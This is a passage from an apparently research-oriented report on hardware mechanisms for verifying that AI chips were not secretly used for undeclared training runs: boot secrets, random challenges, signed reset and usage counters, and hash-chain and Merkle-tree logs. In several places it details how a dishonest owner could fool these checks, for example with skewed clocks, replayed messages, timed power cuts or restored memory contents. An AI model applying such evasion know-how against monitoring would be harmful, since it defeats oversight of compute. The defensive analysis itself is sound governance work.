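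The verifier could ask the processor for a report on the virtual machine, to check that the driver is the standard one. But as the previous section explained, that report contains measurements from when the machine booted, and an administrator may be able to change the software afterwards. Keeping the secret in the GPU's own firmware would be safer, because the owner's software cannot read it there.

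Baker and colleagues outline such an arrangement under the name "secure memory". Chips would keep records of their work in memory, and proof that a chip had stayed powered without interruption would keep the owner from erasing those records unnoticed. One way to get that proof is for the verifier to give the chip a password when it boots. In the opening case, the verifier would check each GPU's report on Monday and send it a random password, encrypted so that only the firmware could read it. The firmware would keep the password in memory that a reset wipes, and never reveal it to the host. On Friday, the firmware would return the password, again encrypted, along with a new nonce. If the owner had reset the GPU on Monday evening, the firmware would no longer have the password.

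The verifier has to encrypt the password to a key that the GPU generates at random at each start. The GPU must sign the public half for the verifier and erase the private half when it resets. If the GPU instead derived the key from its fused secret and its firmware, it would presumably derive the same key at every start with the same firmware. The owner could then record Monday's encrypted message, reset the GPU, do its hidden work, reset the GPU again and replay the message. The firmware would decrypt and store the old password, and on Friday it would give the right answer.

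Baker and colleagues also suggest that the firmware log the time since boot. On Friday, a GPU that had run continuously since Monday would report at least 96 hours. This avoids the password but depends on an accurate clock. In discussing another use of logged time, they warn that an owner might run a chip faster than its rated speed. If the GPU took its time from a clock that the owner could run 5% fast, the clock would count 96 hours in a little over 91 real hours. The owner could do hidden work for more than four hours after Monday's check, restart in confidential mode, and still show the expected figure on Friday.

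A boot secret makes even a predictable schedule useful. The owner who used the chips outside confidential mode for 56 minutes between hourly challenges would pass every challenge, but would destroy the secret each time it left the mode. To complete the 10^25-operation run on 10,000 chips, the owner would have to explain why every chip had lost its secret about 740 times in a month. A check for the secret also needs no short deadline, because an owner that has reset the chip can never recover the secret.

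The weakness is that harmless resets would destroy the secret too. After a driver update, a crash or a repair, the verifier would know only that the chip had reset since the last successful check. If it checked every hour, it could place the reset within an hour, check the chip again and issue a new secret. But if the owner said that a server had been broken for three days, the lost secret wouldn't show whether this was true. NVIDIA would also probably have to add the whole function to its firmware.

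### Lessons from malware that comes and goes

Security researchers have worked on a similar problem in sensors and other small embedded devices, where the attacker is malware rather than a dishonest owner. *CASU* (2022) describes malware that infects a device, stays active for a while, then erases itself and restores the original software before the next check. Researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

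One response is for the device to measure its own memory at scheduled times and keep the results until the verifier collects them, as *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) proposes. Each record contains the time, a hash of the memory and a message authentication code (MAC) over both. Only protected code can use the MAC key, so malware can delete a record but cannot forge one. The records can sit in unprotected storage because a missing or altered record is a sign of trouble.

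This lets the device take measurements more often than the verifier contacts it. If a GPU recorded its mode every five minutes and an inspector collected the records every 30 days, the GPU would need space for 8,640 records to avoid overwriting any before collection. Carpent and colleagues found that collection took only 0.015 milliseconds on a small 1 GHz board, compared with about 286 milliseconds for a new measurement of 10 megabytes of memory.

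Regular self-measurement has the same weakness as hourly challenges, because malware that knows the schedule can leave before each measurement. Carpent and colleagues suggest having the device choose irregular intervals with a random number generator seeded with its secret key, and hiding the timer from other software. On a GPU, this would be like having the random challenger inside the chip. An owner running the GPU in CC-Off would not know when the next record was due, and the verifier would later find that record missing.

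The owner must also be unable to change the device's clock. If the clock is adjustable, malware can delete an incriminating record and set the clock back just before it leaves, and the device then produces a clean record for the time the malware was present. An owner could hide a run the same way.

Carpent and colleagues also considered devices that cannot stop work for a measurement. Such a device could be allowed to abandon a measurement and try again later in the same period, but malware could then report a good reason for abandoning every attempt. The verifier would need other information to judge whether the reason was real. An accelerator's owner could likewise blame a training run for every missed measurement.

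De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon argue that self-measurement always leaves gaps, and that keeping the gaps short takes up much of the processor's time. Their example is a small microcontroller that needs 3.6 million processor cycles, about half a second, to measure four kilobytes of memory. If malware can do its work in a million cycles, the device must start each measurement less than a million cycles after the last one ends. It can then spend at most 1/(1 + 3.6), or about 22%, of its time on useful work.

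The overhead would be much lower for an accelerator, because a hidden visit to CC-Off takes at least four minutes on the assumptions above. If each check interrupted the chip for a full second, one check every four minutes would take about 0.4% of its time. Repeating a GPU report may also take little work, because the GPU measures its firmware at start-up and then signs the stored values on request. But a new signature on old measurements would not reveal firmware that someone had altered since start-up.

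De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon set a stricter goal than checking frequently. The verifier picks a time in the past, and an attacker wins if it can produce a valid reply even though the device's program memory differed from the expected contents at some point since then. A scheme is secure if no feasible attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. Their design, RATA, meets this goal with a small piece of hardware that detects any change to program memory and records the time in a location that software cannot alter. Every attestation covers that location, so the verifier can learn from a single reply how long the memory has been unchanged.

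A second version needs no clock. After a change, the hardware stores the verifier's next challenge and keeps it until another change occurs. The verifier knows when it sent each challenge, so the stored one dates the last change. The hardware treats every reset as a change. If a GPU in the opening case had this hardware and had run undisturbed since January, Friday's reply would contain a challenge from January. But after the reset on Thursday evening, the reply would contain Friday's own challenge, and the verifier would know that the GPU had reset since Monday. The hardware has to authenticate each request, because otherwise the owner could reset the GPU and feed it a challenge that looked older.

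Like the boot secret, RATA reveals that a change has occurred, but it does so by recording the change rather than by losing a secret. The researchers built and formally verified it for a type of microcontroller that has a few kilobytes of memory and runs programs only from a fixed region. A GPU receives new programs all the time, so a record of changes to its code would always show one from moments ago. RATA's record of resets would be more useful on a GPU, but it would have to keep working in CC-Off, and owners would have to be unable to clear it. The next section considers a third option, a counter of resets. RATA's threat model assumes that an attacker can control all the device's software and reprogram the device through a cable, but cannot alter the hardware.

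### Chips that check one another

Large AI jobs run on many connected chips, and each chip could check its neighbours, so the verifier does not have to send every challenge itself. Baker and colleagues suggest this for a cluster where the owner mixes compliant chips with chips that lack the required firmware. In such a cluster, the non-compliant chips could exchange data without recording it, or a non-compliant processor could send unlogged instructions to a compliant GPU.

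As a remedy, they propose that each compliant chip require its neighbours to present a verifier-signed certificate showing that they run the required firmware. Alternatively, the main processor could list the cluster's chips in the signed record of each job, so that the verifier would notice an unexpected or missing chip. To make sure a chip stays in the cluster after joining, the chips could encrypt the traffic between them or challenge one another from time to time.

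Encryption could work here much as the boot secret does. Suppose each pair of GPUs in an eight-GPU server agrees on a random key at start-up and keeps it only in memory. If the owner resets one GPU to CC-Off, that GPU loses all seven of its keys. The other seven would stop receiving replies from it, and it would have to set up new keys with them after returning to confidential mode. They could report the interruption to the verifier at the next check, even days later.

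This works well against an owner that removes a few chips from a busy cluster. But if the owner resets all eight GPUs in a server together, none of them keeps a record of what happened. For a large hidden run, the owner would probably want to take whole servers anyway. The group of chips that check one another therefore has to be larger than any group the owner could practically reset at once, and it might have to span buildings. Otherwise, the chips have to report each departure to a record outside the cluster before the owner can reset them too.

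### Sites with no outside connection

Baker and colleagues note that random queries requiring fast replies may be incompatible with an air gap, the complete separation of a computer system from outside networks. A verifier cannot get a reply within ten seconds from a building with no outside connection. Military and intelligence sites often use air gaps, and some AI developers might want them to protect their model weights.

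Evidence that does not depend on speed would suit such a site better. An inspector could bring a boot secret on Monday and check it on Friday, or collect a month of self-measurements on a storage device. The verifier could also install a sealed challenger inside the site to send random challenges and store the results. This would restore the short deadline, but only if the owner could not open the challenger or predict its challenges.

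Some sites might allow a connection that carries data only outwards. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has drafted models that may help. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) defines three ways to deliver evidence: challenge and response, which this account has assumed so far; "uni-directional" attestation, in which a device can send evidence without a separate request each time; and streaming, in which evidence keeps flowing. The task force's list of drafts, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, also includes one for subscribing to a stream of attestation events.

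Evidence sent without a request carries no new nonce from the verifier, so the verifier needs another way to know that it is fresh, such as a trustworthy timestamp. A constant stream would prove very little if the owner could prepare a week of messages in advance. A pause in the stream is as ambiguous as a missed ping, since a hidden run or a broken cable could cause either.

Fast replies can reveal a chip's location too. Harack and colleagues describe checks that use a chip's response time to limit how far away it could be, since no signal travels faster than light. They warn that exact locations are very sensitive for organisations such as armed forces. A reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip less than about 1,500 kilometres from the challenger. The owner could obscure the distance by adding a random delay of up to a few seconds, which a ten-second deadline would allow.

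### The load on a large cluster

Pinging 10,000 GPUs every five seconds would require 2,000 signed replies a second, and pinging 100,000 would require 20,000. The replies could be short, with an occasional full report, but the verifier would still need a system to handle them around the clock. Sending each of 100,000 GPUs one random challenge a day would require about one reply a second. This seems the better choice for most purposes because, by the calculations above, it would expose a large hidden run almost immediately. Carpent and colleagues point out that a group of devices can also stagger its measurements so that only a few devices stop work at any time. This matters in training, where one delayed chip can hold up the others.

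Cloud customers may end up paying for some of the necessary equipment. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, says in its post *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that customers now expect continuous remote proof that the machines running their sensitive work are genuine and behaving correctly. It also warns that large AI computers have almost no spare capacity, and that a single false failure could condemn hardware worth millions. At 2,000 replies a second, a fault in one reply per million would cause about 170 false alarms a day, so a verifier that sends constant pings could not treat every missed reply as a violation.

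### A chip that never left can still hide work

An owner can also keep the GPU in confidential mode and swap the declared virtual machine for another, as in the previous section's example. A boot secret would probably expose the swap, because the GPU has to reset between the two machines' sessions and would lose the secret. Random challenges would be less useful, because the GPU would miss only the few that came during a restart.

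Neither method would catch an owner who loaded undeclared training code into a virtual machine that was already running. The GPU would not reset, so it would keep the secret and answer every ping correctly.

To catch this owner, the continuously attested firmware would have to record the work the chips do. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would do this by signing a certificate for each workload. Continuous attestation would then show that the firmware making the certificates had been in place all week. But the firmware would also have to recognise a model's weights and training data when the owner had disguised them, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

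## Could counters inside the chip reveal time in another mode?

A boot secret shows whether a GPU has reset since the last check, but a harmless restart destroys it just as a hidden run would. A counter in permanent storage would survive both. Suppose each GPU in the opening case counts its startups, and one GPU's signed reports give the count as 41 on Monday and 43 on Friday. The verifier would know that the GPU had reset twice in between, which is enough to leave confidential mode and return. Other counters could show how long the GPU spent outside that mode, or how much work it did.

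### What the counter has to do

The counter must be monotonic, so that its value can rise but never fall. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that it must keep its value while the chip is off, because the owner could otherwise clear it by cutting the power. For the same reason, it must survive a change of mode, so it has to be stored where the reset does not wipe it.

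The counter must also never overflow, meaning return to zero after reaching the largest number it can hold. If it did, an owner could run hidden work until the count came back to where it started. Overflow is mainly a problem for fast counts. An H100 goes through roughly two billion clock cycles a second, so a 32-bit cycle counter would overflow about every two seconds and a 48-bit one about every 39 hours. A 64-bit counter would take about 290 years to overflow.

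The owner's software must not be able to write to the counter. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the performance counters GPUs already have, so those counters are unsuitable. The chip must also sign each reading together with the verifier's nonce, or the owner could present an old reading as a new one.

A signature does not prove that the number was correct when the chip signed it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a secure cryptographic module gives untrustworthy results if someone has corrupted its input. The path from the counting circuit to the signing circuit therefore needs as much protection as the signing key.

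### Counting resets and changes of mode

An event counter adds one each time a particular event happens. The simplest kind counts resets. A GPU's mode changes only at a reset, so an unchanged count between two readings can prove that the GPU stayed in the same mode.

Suppose a GPU passes its checks on Monday and Friday, and its reset count has risen by one in between. Monday's report shows that the GPU was in confidential mode until the reset, and Friday's shows that it has been in confidential mode since, so the owner had no opportunity to use another mode. If the count has risen by two, the verifier does not know which mode the GPU was in between the two resets. In general, k resets between two passing reports leave k − 1 sessions unexplained. An owner that restarts its GPUs once a month for an update could therefore still show an unbroken record, as long as each GPU passes a check between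 restarts.

A count of resets would not work well for an owner that resets its GPUs between tenants, since a busy month would include dozens of sessions. A count of mode changes would work better, because it would stay the same when tenants changed within confidential mode and rise by two for each visit to another mode.

Event counters have a practical advantage because the GPU's firmware could increment them during start-up, before any of the owner's software runs. Nothing would have to keep counting while the protections were off.

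The numbers are also small enough for unusual kinds of storage. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning fuses one at a time and counting the burnt ones, though they think this is practical only for rare events, such as activating a licence. Nobody can lower the count without restoring a fuse. With 1,000 fuses, a GPU that reset ten times a day would run out in 100 days, while one that changed mode ten times a year would have enough for a century. The verifier would have to treat a fully burnt row as no evidence, because an owner could use up the fuses on purpose.

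A count of events does not show how long anything lasted. Two resets could enclose four minutes outside confidential mode or four days.

### Counting hours

A time counter would record how long a device spent in another mode. Baker and colleagues propose one that rises on every clock cycle that a device runs without properly signed firmware. If the counter showed the same value on Friday as on Monday, the device would have run no such cycles in between, however many times it had reset. The verifier could read the counter once a year and still learn the total.

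To work for confidential mode, the proposed counter would have to rise on every cycle outside that mode, whoever signed the firmware. Baker and colleagues designed it to catch missing firmware, but an NVIDIA GPU presumably runs firmware signed by NVIDIA in CC-Off as well. A counter that checked only for the manufacturer's signature would therefore not rise during the three hidden days in the opening case.

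A second counter for time spent in confidential mode would also help. If the chip counts only time outside that mode, the verifier can't distinguish a week with no such time from a week in which a fault stopped the counter. With two counters, the verifier can add the readings and compare the sum with the time elapsed on its own clock. If 96 hours have passed and the counters total only 20, the GPU was off for most of that time or something is wrong with the counters.

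### Counting work

A work counter would record the work the chip did while it was running. O'Gara and colleagues call such devices secure meters, and propose that chips sign the readings so that a developer could prove how much computation a training run used. The chip would create a pair of keys and share the public key before any measurement began. It would sign each reading with the private key, and the verifier would check the signature as it would for an attestation report.

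Different counters would reveal different aspects of a chip's work. Counting arithmetic operations measures the total work directly. Heavy traffic between chips suggests that many of them were training or running one model together. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument by James Petrie, one of their co-authors, that clock cycles are a good choice if a chip counts only one thing, because they are relatively easy to track, less at risk of tampering and a good proxy for operations. They also see value in counting several things at once, since an owner who falsified one count would have to make the others match.

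Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip count the certificates it has issued or begun, because an owner might hide a workload by deleting the certificate that the chip signed for it. If the count rose by ten and the owner handed over eight certificates, the verifier would know that two were missing. The next section considers sequence numbers on log entries, which work similarly. But a GPU in CC-Off would probably not be running the firmware that issues certificates, so the count would not rise during work in that mode.

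### What existing standards and chips count

Most servers already contain a chip that counts its own resets and can sign the count. This chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), is a small security processor, usually on the motherboard, that stores keys and signs statements about the machine. According to tpm2-tools' manual page *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the command for reading a TPM's clock reports how long the TPM has been powered on, a 32-bit count of its resets, and a count of lesser interruptions called restarts. A TPM can include these values in an attestation, according to *Class TPMS_TIME_INFO*, a reference page for programmers. At one reset a second, the 32-bit count would take 136 years to overflow.

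A sudden power cut can stop a TPM from saving its latest clock value. To handle this, TPM code published by Android marks the clock as unsafe if the TPM did not shut down in an orderly way, so anyone reading the clock knows it may have gone backwards.

The TPM's counters are unsuitable here, though, for two reasons. An owner able to clear the TPM could set its clock and reset count back to zero. The larger problem is that these counters track the TPM, not the GPUs. An administrator can reset a GPU while the server keeps running, so in the opening case the TPM's reset count could be the same on Friday as on Monday.

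A GPU could report its own count in a standard format. In April 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), which defines the fields that a device can put in a signed report. The fields, called claims, include:

- **Boot count**: how many times the device has started, which requires storage that lasts through a loss of power.
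- **Uptime**: the number of seconds since the last start.
- **Boot seed**: a value created at each start, so that reports from different sessions look different.

With these claims, the verifier would have caught the owner in the opening case. Friday's boot count would be two higher than Monday's, the uptime would place the last boot on Thursday evening, and the boot seed would be different. The seed serves the same purpose as the boot secret in the previous section, but it doesn't have to be secret because the chip signs it.

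The standard also has a debug status claim with five levels. "Enabled" means that some debugging facility is on now. "Disabled" means that all of them are off now but might have been on earlier. "Disabled since boot" means that all of them have been off since the last start. "Disabled permanently" means that only the manufacturer can turn debugging back on, and "disabled fully and permanently" means that nobody can.

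A verifier learns more if a chip reports debugging as "disabled permanently" rather than "disabled since boot". An owner could debug a chip on Tuesday, restart it on Thursday and truthfully report "disabled since boot" on Friday. "Disabled permanently" would rule out debugging for the whole week, unless the manufacturer had helped the owner. But the claim describes debugging, not confidential mode, so a GPU in CC-Off with its debugging facilities locked could presumably also report "disabled permanently". The IETF standard states that a claim about a whole device does not extend to its parts, so a server's debug status does not establish the status of its GPUs.

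The *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, sets out which claims data-centre devices, including accelerators, should report. It requires a nonce and the debug status, but uptime, boot count and boot seed are optional, so manufacturers can leave them out. The profile describes its optional claims as "typically non-verifiable" and mainly informative. This makes sense for a customer who checks a device once and has no reference value for its boot count, but a verifier who checks the same device repeatedly can compare each reading with the previous one.

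The profile also allows counters that the IETF standard does not define. A manufacturer can add up to five of its own claims, each of which should be at most 100 bytes. One claim could hold twelve 64-bit numbers, more than enough to record the hours spent and operations run in each of an NVIDIA GPU's modes.

Intel On Demand is a weaker precedent. O'Gara and colleagues mention it as a system already in commercial use, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. It shows that a manufacturer can sell chips that enforce licences. They do not mention signed records of use, so their description does not show that a chip already reports its work in a form an outsider could trust.

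NVIDIA's GPUs keep many counters, but they don't sign the counts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), citing a RAND analysis, lists on-chip performance counters in the H100 for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, NVLink and PCIe traffic, and power. NVIDIA's management software also shows the host how much energy a GPU has used since the driver last loaded, and keeps a lifetime total of certain memory errors.

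| Count | What it covers | Does the device sign it? | What it would show in the opening case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM reset count | Resets of the server's TPM | Yes | Nothing, if only the GPUs reset |
| Boot count in an IETF token | Starts of the device | Yes, if the manufacturer includes it | Two resets |
| Uptime in an IETF token | Time since the last start | Yes, if the manufacturer includes it | A start on Thursday evening |
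| H100 performance counters | Operations, traffic and power | NVIDIA documents no signed form | Nothing, because users can reset them |
| NVIDIA's energy total | Energy since the driver loaded | NVIDIA documents no signed form | Nothing, once the driver has reloaded |

None of these counts appears in the documented contents of the GPU's attestation report, so a verifier of NVIDIA GPUs today should assume it has no signed count of resets, hours or work.

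### A worked reading

Suppose a future GPU has signed counters for resets and for hours in each mode. A verifier takes two readings 720 hours (30 days) apart, and the GPU is in confidential mode both times. Between the readings, the reset counter rises by three, and the time counters rise by 655 hours in confidential mode and 50 hours in another mode. That totals 705 hours, so the GPU seems to have had no power for the other 15.

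The owner now has 50 hours to explain. At the rate used earlier, 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the chip could have performed

50 × 3,600 × (4×10^14) ≈ 7×10^19 operations

in that time. At its advertised peak of about 10^15 operations a second, the limit would be 1.8×10^20. Without the counters, the verifier could have ruled out hidden work only since the last reset, so nearly the whole month might have been in doubt.

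The reset count of three means that the month had four sessions, and the two passing reports show that the first and last were in confidential mode. The 50 hours must therefore belong to one or both of the middle sessions, at least one of which lasted 25 hours or more. If the owner claimed to have run a ten-minute diagnostic test every night, the verifier would know that the claim was false.

The counters do not show whether the GPU ran any operations, or what they were. It might have been training an undeclared model, serving a customer who did not want confidential mode, or sitting idle awaiting repair.

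An energy counter would help separate these cases. An H100 can draw about 700 watts. If it draws 100 watts when idle, 50 idle hours would use 5 kilowatt-hours and 50 hours at full power would use 35. A reading of 8 kilowatt-hours would allow only five hours at full power, or about 7×10^18 operations. The verifier should add a margin, because a chip that runs below full power can often do more work with the same energy. Even with a reading of 35 kilowatt-hours, the verifier could not tell a secret training run from an ordinary customer's work.

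The owner could also run undeclared software during the 655 hours in confidential mode. That is enough time for about 9×10^20 operations, 13 times as many as in the 50 hours, and the time counters would read the same whether or not the software was declared.

One chip's 7×10^19 operations are a tiny part of a 10^25-operation run, but the same reading on each of 10,000 chips would leave 7×10^23 operations to explain. A later section covers totals across a whole data centre.

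### Counting while the protections are off

The counter matters most when the GPU is outside confidential mode, but that is also when the counter is least protected. In CC-Off, administrators on the host could change a counter stored in an ordinary register, and a counter that depended on firmware loaded only in confidential mode would stop when that mode ended. Time and work counters therefore need dedicated hardware that runs in every mode and that only the chip's security circuits can write to.

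NVIDIA's GPUs may not have a good place for these counters yet. The security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended a region of the chip devoted entirely to security, because a simple component is easier to protect. Baker and colleagues say that leading AI chips lack such a region, and that NVIDIA's GPUs rely on a processor with broader duties.

Storing the count outside the GPU would be cheaper but less safe. NVIDIA already keeps the mode setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and new firmware might be able to store a signed reset count there too. But an owner with access to the circuit board could copy the memory's contents, do hidden work, and then write the old contents back. The signature would still be valid because the GPU did sign that count. Preventing this would require storing part of the count inside the GPU's package, for example in fuses.

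NVIDIA switches off performance counters in confidential mode to protect tenants from leaks. If a work counter kept running in that mode, the risk would depend on how detailed its readings were. An attacker who reads performance counters thousands of times a second can follow a program step by step, while a single monthly total reveals little except how busy the GPU was. A secure meter could keep its running value hidden and release only occasional, rounded totals. Some customers might object even to that, since a cloud provider's totals would include their work.

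### Saving the count without wearing out the storage

Permanent storage is slow and wears out. Flash memory, which O'Gara and colleagues consider a likely choice, can take only a limited number of writes. If a flash cell lasts for 100,000 writes, a common rating, saving a count every second would wear it out in about 28 hours. If the count were saved once an hour, the cell would last more than 11 years.

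If the chip saved its time counter only once an hour, the owner could cheat by running hidden work for 59 minutes, cutting the power before the next save, and starting again. Each cut would erase the unsaved time, so the counter might show none of it even after a month. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor, which stores a little electrical energy, so that the chip could save the latest value as the power failed.

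They also describe a method that needs no capacitor, in which the chip rounds the count up at every start. A GPU that saved its count hourly could add a full hour each time, so the owner could never gain by cutting the power. In the worked reading, this would add three hours to the total. The GPU would also have to save its mode at the start of each session, so that it rounds up the right time counter after a power cut.

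A reset counter would also expose the 59-minute trick, because the trick would raise the count by about 700 in a month. This is a good reason to have both kinds of counter.

### Missing power and altered clocks

A GPU's counters don't advance while it has no power. It can't compute then either, so the gap in the count matters only if the verifier can't be sure that the GPU was off. In the worked reading, the verifier got the 15 hours by subtracting the 705 hours the counters recorded from the 720 hours that had passed. If the chip's clock had run about 2% slow, the GPU could have been on for all 720 hours.

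O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a battery in a sealed enclosure with the chip, so that monitoring continues through restarts, shipping and storage. The enclosure could treat a complete loss of power as tampering and, for instance, delete the chip's keys. A clock running on the battery could directly record how long the chip was without power, but the owner might try to alter the clock. O'Gara and colleagues note that changes in temperature or interference with the power supply could make it run fast or slow.

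An owner that wants to understate a GPU's hidden hours needs a slow clock, whereas overstating its running time, as in the previous section, takes a fast one. If the time counter used a separate clock that the owner could run 10% slow, the counter would record more than 55 real hours as 50, and the missing hours would look like time without power.

Counting clock cycles avoids much of this problem if the counter uses the same clock as the circuits that do the matrix arithmetic. If the owner slowed that clock to hide time, the chip's work would slow equally. If the owner ran the chip faster than its rated speed, the chip would do more work each hour, but the counter would also rise faster.

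The verifier can then calculate the most work the cycles allow without converting them to hours. At two billion cycles and 10^15 operations a second, an H100 performs at most about 500,000 operations per cycle. A rise of 3.6×10^14 cycles therefore allows up to 1.8×10^20 operations, whether the cycles took 40 hours or 60. The calculation depends on the chip's true specifications, and Baker and colleagues warn that a designer the verifier doesn't trust might understate them.

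### From proposals to working meters

O'Gara and colleagues published their proposal for signed usage measurements in May 2025, after a workshop the previous August, and present it as a subject for research. Monotonic counters, meters and permanent storage are already in use, but their designers had other attackers in mind, so O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test these parts against an owner with physical access to the chip. They suggest starting with reprogrammable chips because chip makers might not cooperate.

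There was still no working prototype by April 2026, according to Ansari, who rates the on-chip counting of operations as "requires R&D". In his scale, that means the idea is technically plausible but nobody has built a working version. He describes three designs:

- **Many small blocks.** Petrie proposes spreading up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance of work that runs down as the chip computes. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of them, but they would have no single protective enclosure.
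- **A separate processor.** A "guarantee processor" would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, watch all its instructions and data transfers, and count its operations. The enclosure would be easier to harden, but the whole scheme would depend on one component. Nobody has yet published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.
- **Adapted performance counters.** This would be the cheapest option, because the counters already exist. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner, since NVIDIA built the counters for debugging and firmware can reach them.

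Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers are likely to cooperate, and the enclosed processor where more is at stake. The verifier in the opening case does not trust the owner, so adapted counters would not be enough.

He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. A simple reset counter should be quicker to build than a meter for operations, but if it needs new hardware, it will not help with existing GPUs. Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacing those with four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, which would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

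## Could an append-only log prove that nothing was left out?

The counters in the previous section could show a verifier that a GPU had reset twice, or had spent 50 hours outside confidential mode, but not what it was doing. A log could add what happened and when. In an append-only log, a reader can detect whether anyone has deleted or altered an earlier entry. The cryptography behind this is well tested, but it protects only the entries someone has written, so an owner hiding a training run would not log it.

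### A chain of hashes

The simplest construction is a hash chain. Each new entry goes through a hash function together with the hash of everything before it:

h₁₀₀ = H(h₉₉ ‖ entry 100).

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Common hash functions produce a 32-byte output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same output. If the owner altered entry 12, h₁₂ would change, and so would every later hash up to h₁₀₀. A verifier who had kept only the 32 bytes of h₁₀₀ would therefore notice a change to any entry in the list.

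A chain is slow to check, though. To confirm that entry 12 belongs to it, the verifier has to recompute every step from there to the end, which could mean a million steps if the chain has a million entries. The owner would also have to hand over material about all the later entries.

### A tree of hashes

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. It hashes each entry, then each pair of neighbouring hashes, then each pair of those results, until a single hash remains, called the root. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses such trees. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify its version 2.0 and work through a tree with seven entries. To prove that entry 4 is in that tree, the log supplies three hashes: one of entry 3, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 7. The reader then takes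 these steps:

1. Hash entry 4, and combine the result with the hash of entry 3. This gives the hash covering entries 3 and 4.
2. Combine that with the hash covering entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash covering entries 1 to 4.
3. Combine that with the hash covering entries 5 to 7, and compare the result with the root.

If they match, entry 4 is in the log. The reader never sees the other six entries.

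Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (slightly under 2²⁰) needs a proof of about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 640 bytes.

The tree can also prove that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has seven today. Yesterday's root is the hash covering entries 1 to 4. The log supplies the hash covering entries 5 to 7, and the reader combines the two and checks that the result is today's root. If it is, the first four entries have not changed. Most log sizes need a few more hashes, but according to Laurie and colleagues, a log of n entries never needs more than log₂ n, rounded up, plus one. For a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

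### Integrity, consistency and completeness

A verifier wants three guarantees from a log. Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries. Consistency means that all readers see the same log. Completeness means that the log contains every event that belongs in it.

Hashes provide integrity as soon as a reader receives a root, but they provide consistency only if readers compare their roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can get around their checks by showing different versions to different clients, so they treat each log as a trusted third party and leave a remedy to other work. If several states were monitoring one owner, their inspectors could compare roots. If one inspector held a root for 800 entries and another a root for 1,000, they could ask for a proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which an owner who kept two versions couldn't produce.

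An append-only log cannot prove that it is complete. A log of 1,000 entries is equally valid whether 1,000 or 1,001 events took place. For example, *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes an archive of GPU benchmark results in which every number carries a hash of the observation and the check behind it, so a reader can audit the whole archive offline. This protects the published numbers, but an experimenter could still run a test and leave it out of the archive, and all the hashes would match.

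Completeness therefore depends on who writes the log, and on whether that writer is running when the event happens.

### What three existing logs prove

Servers with a TPM, the small security processor from the previous section, usually keep an event log as they start. Each piece of start-up software measures the next before running it, adds the measurement to the log, and sends it to the TPM. The TPM hashes the measurement together with the current value of a register and stores the result in that register. The register therefore holds the latest value of a hash chain, and software cannot set it to a value of its choice. The TPM signs this value, and a verifier recomputes the chain from the log to check that the two match.

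This gives good evidence of what the server loaded during its latest start, and in what order, but not of earlier sessions, because a restart clears those registers. It also omits anything the software doesn't measure, so a change of GPU mode while the server stayed on would leave no entry unless the owner's software added one.

An entry can also leave out information that is needed later. In a 2024 message to other Linux developers, Wunner pointed out that when a server challenges an attached device to prove its identity, the standard log entry holds only the nonce. The device's signature covers a hash of all the messages the two exchanged, so someone who reads the log afterwards can't check the signature again.

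Certificate Transparency goes further towards completeness. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, and browsers are meant to eventually reject any certificate that is not in a log. An authority could still issue one secretly, but nobody could use it to impersonate a website to a browser that checks. Authorities have a reason to log everything because browsers would refuse unlogged certificates, and the tree only makes that refusal easy to carry out.

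A hidden training run has no equivalent of the browser, because the owner doesn't need an outsider to accept the model. A rule could create that need. Baker and colleagues list a possible check that any model in large-scale use has a declared training history. This would only work where someone checks, and the owner could avoid that by keeping the model for its own use or copying the weights to hardware outside the monitoring system.

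Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a log that also relies on refusal. Apple publishes measurements of all the service's software in an append-only log, and a user's device won't encrypt a request for a server unless the server's attested measurements match a release in that log. The servers in Apple's original design have no remote shell and cannot enable Developer Mode. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that outsiders can use to check the log's consistency.

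The user therefore knows that Apple has publicly listed the software handling the request. The Trusted Computing Group notes that such logs stop an operator from secretly deploying a malicious version, but don't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software. Apple's log also records releases, not jobs, so it would look the same however many requests a server had handled, and whether or not Apple had used the hardware for something else before adding it to the service.

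| Log | What it can prove | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TPM event log | Which software a server measured during its latest start | Earlier sessions, and anything the software did not measure |
| Certificate Transparency | That a certificate is in the log, and that the log has only grown | Certificates that nobody submitted |
| Apple's software log | That a server handling a request runs a listed release | Which jobs ran, and what the hardware did outside the service |

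### What an accelerator would record

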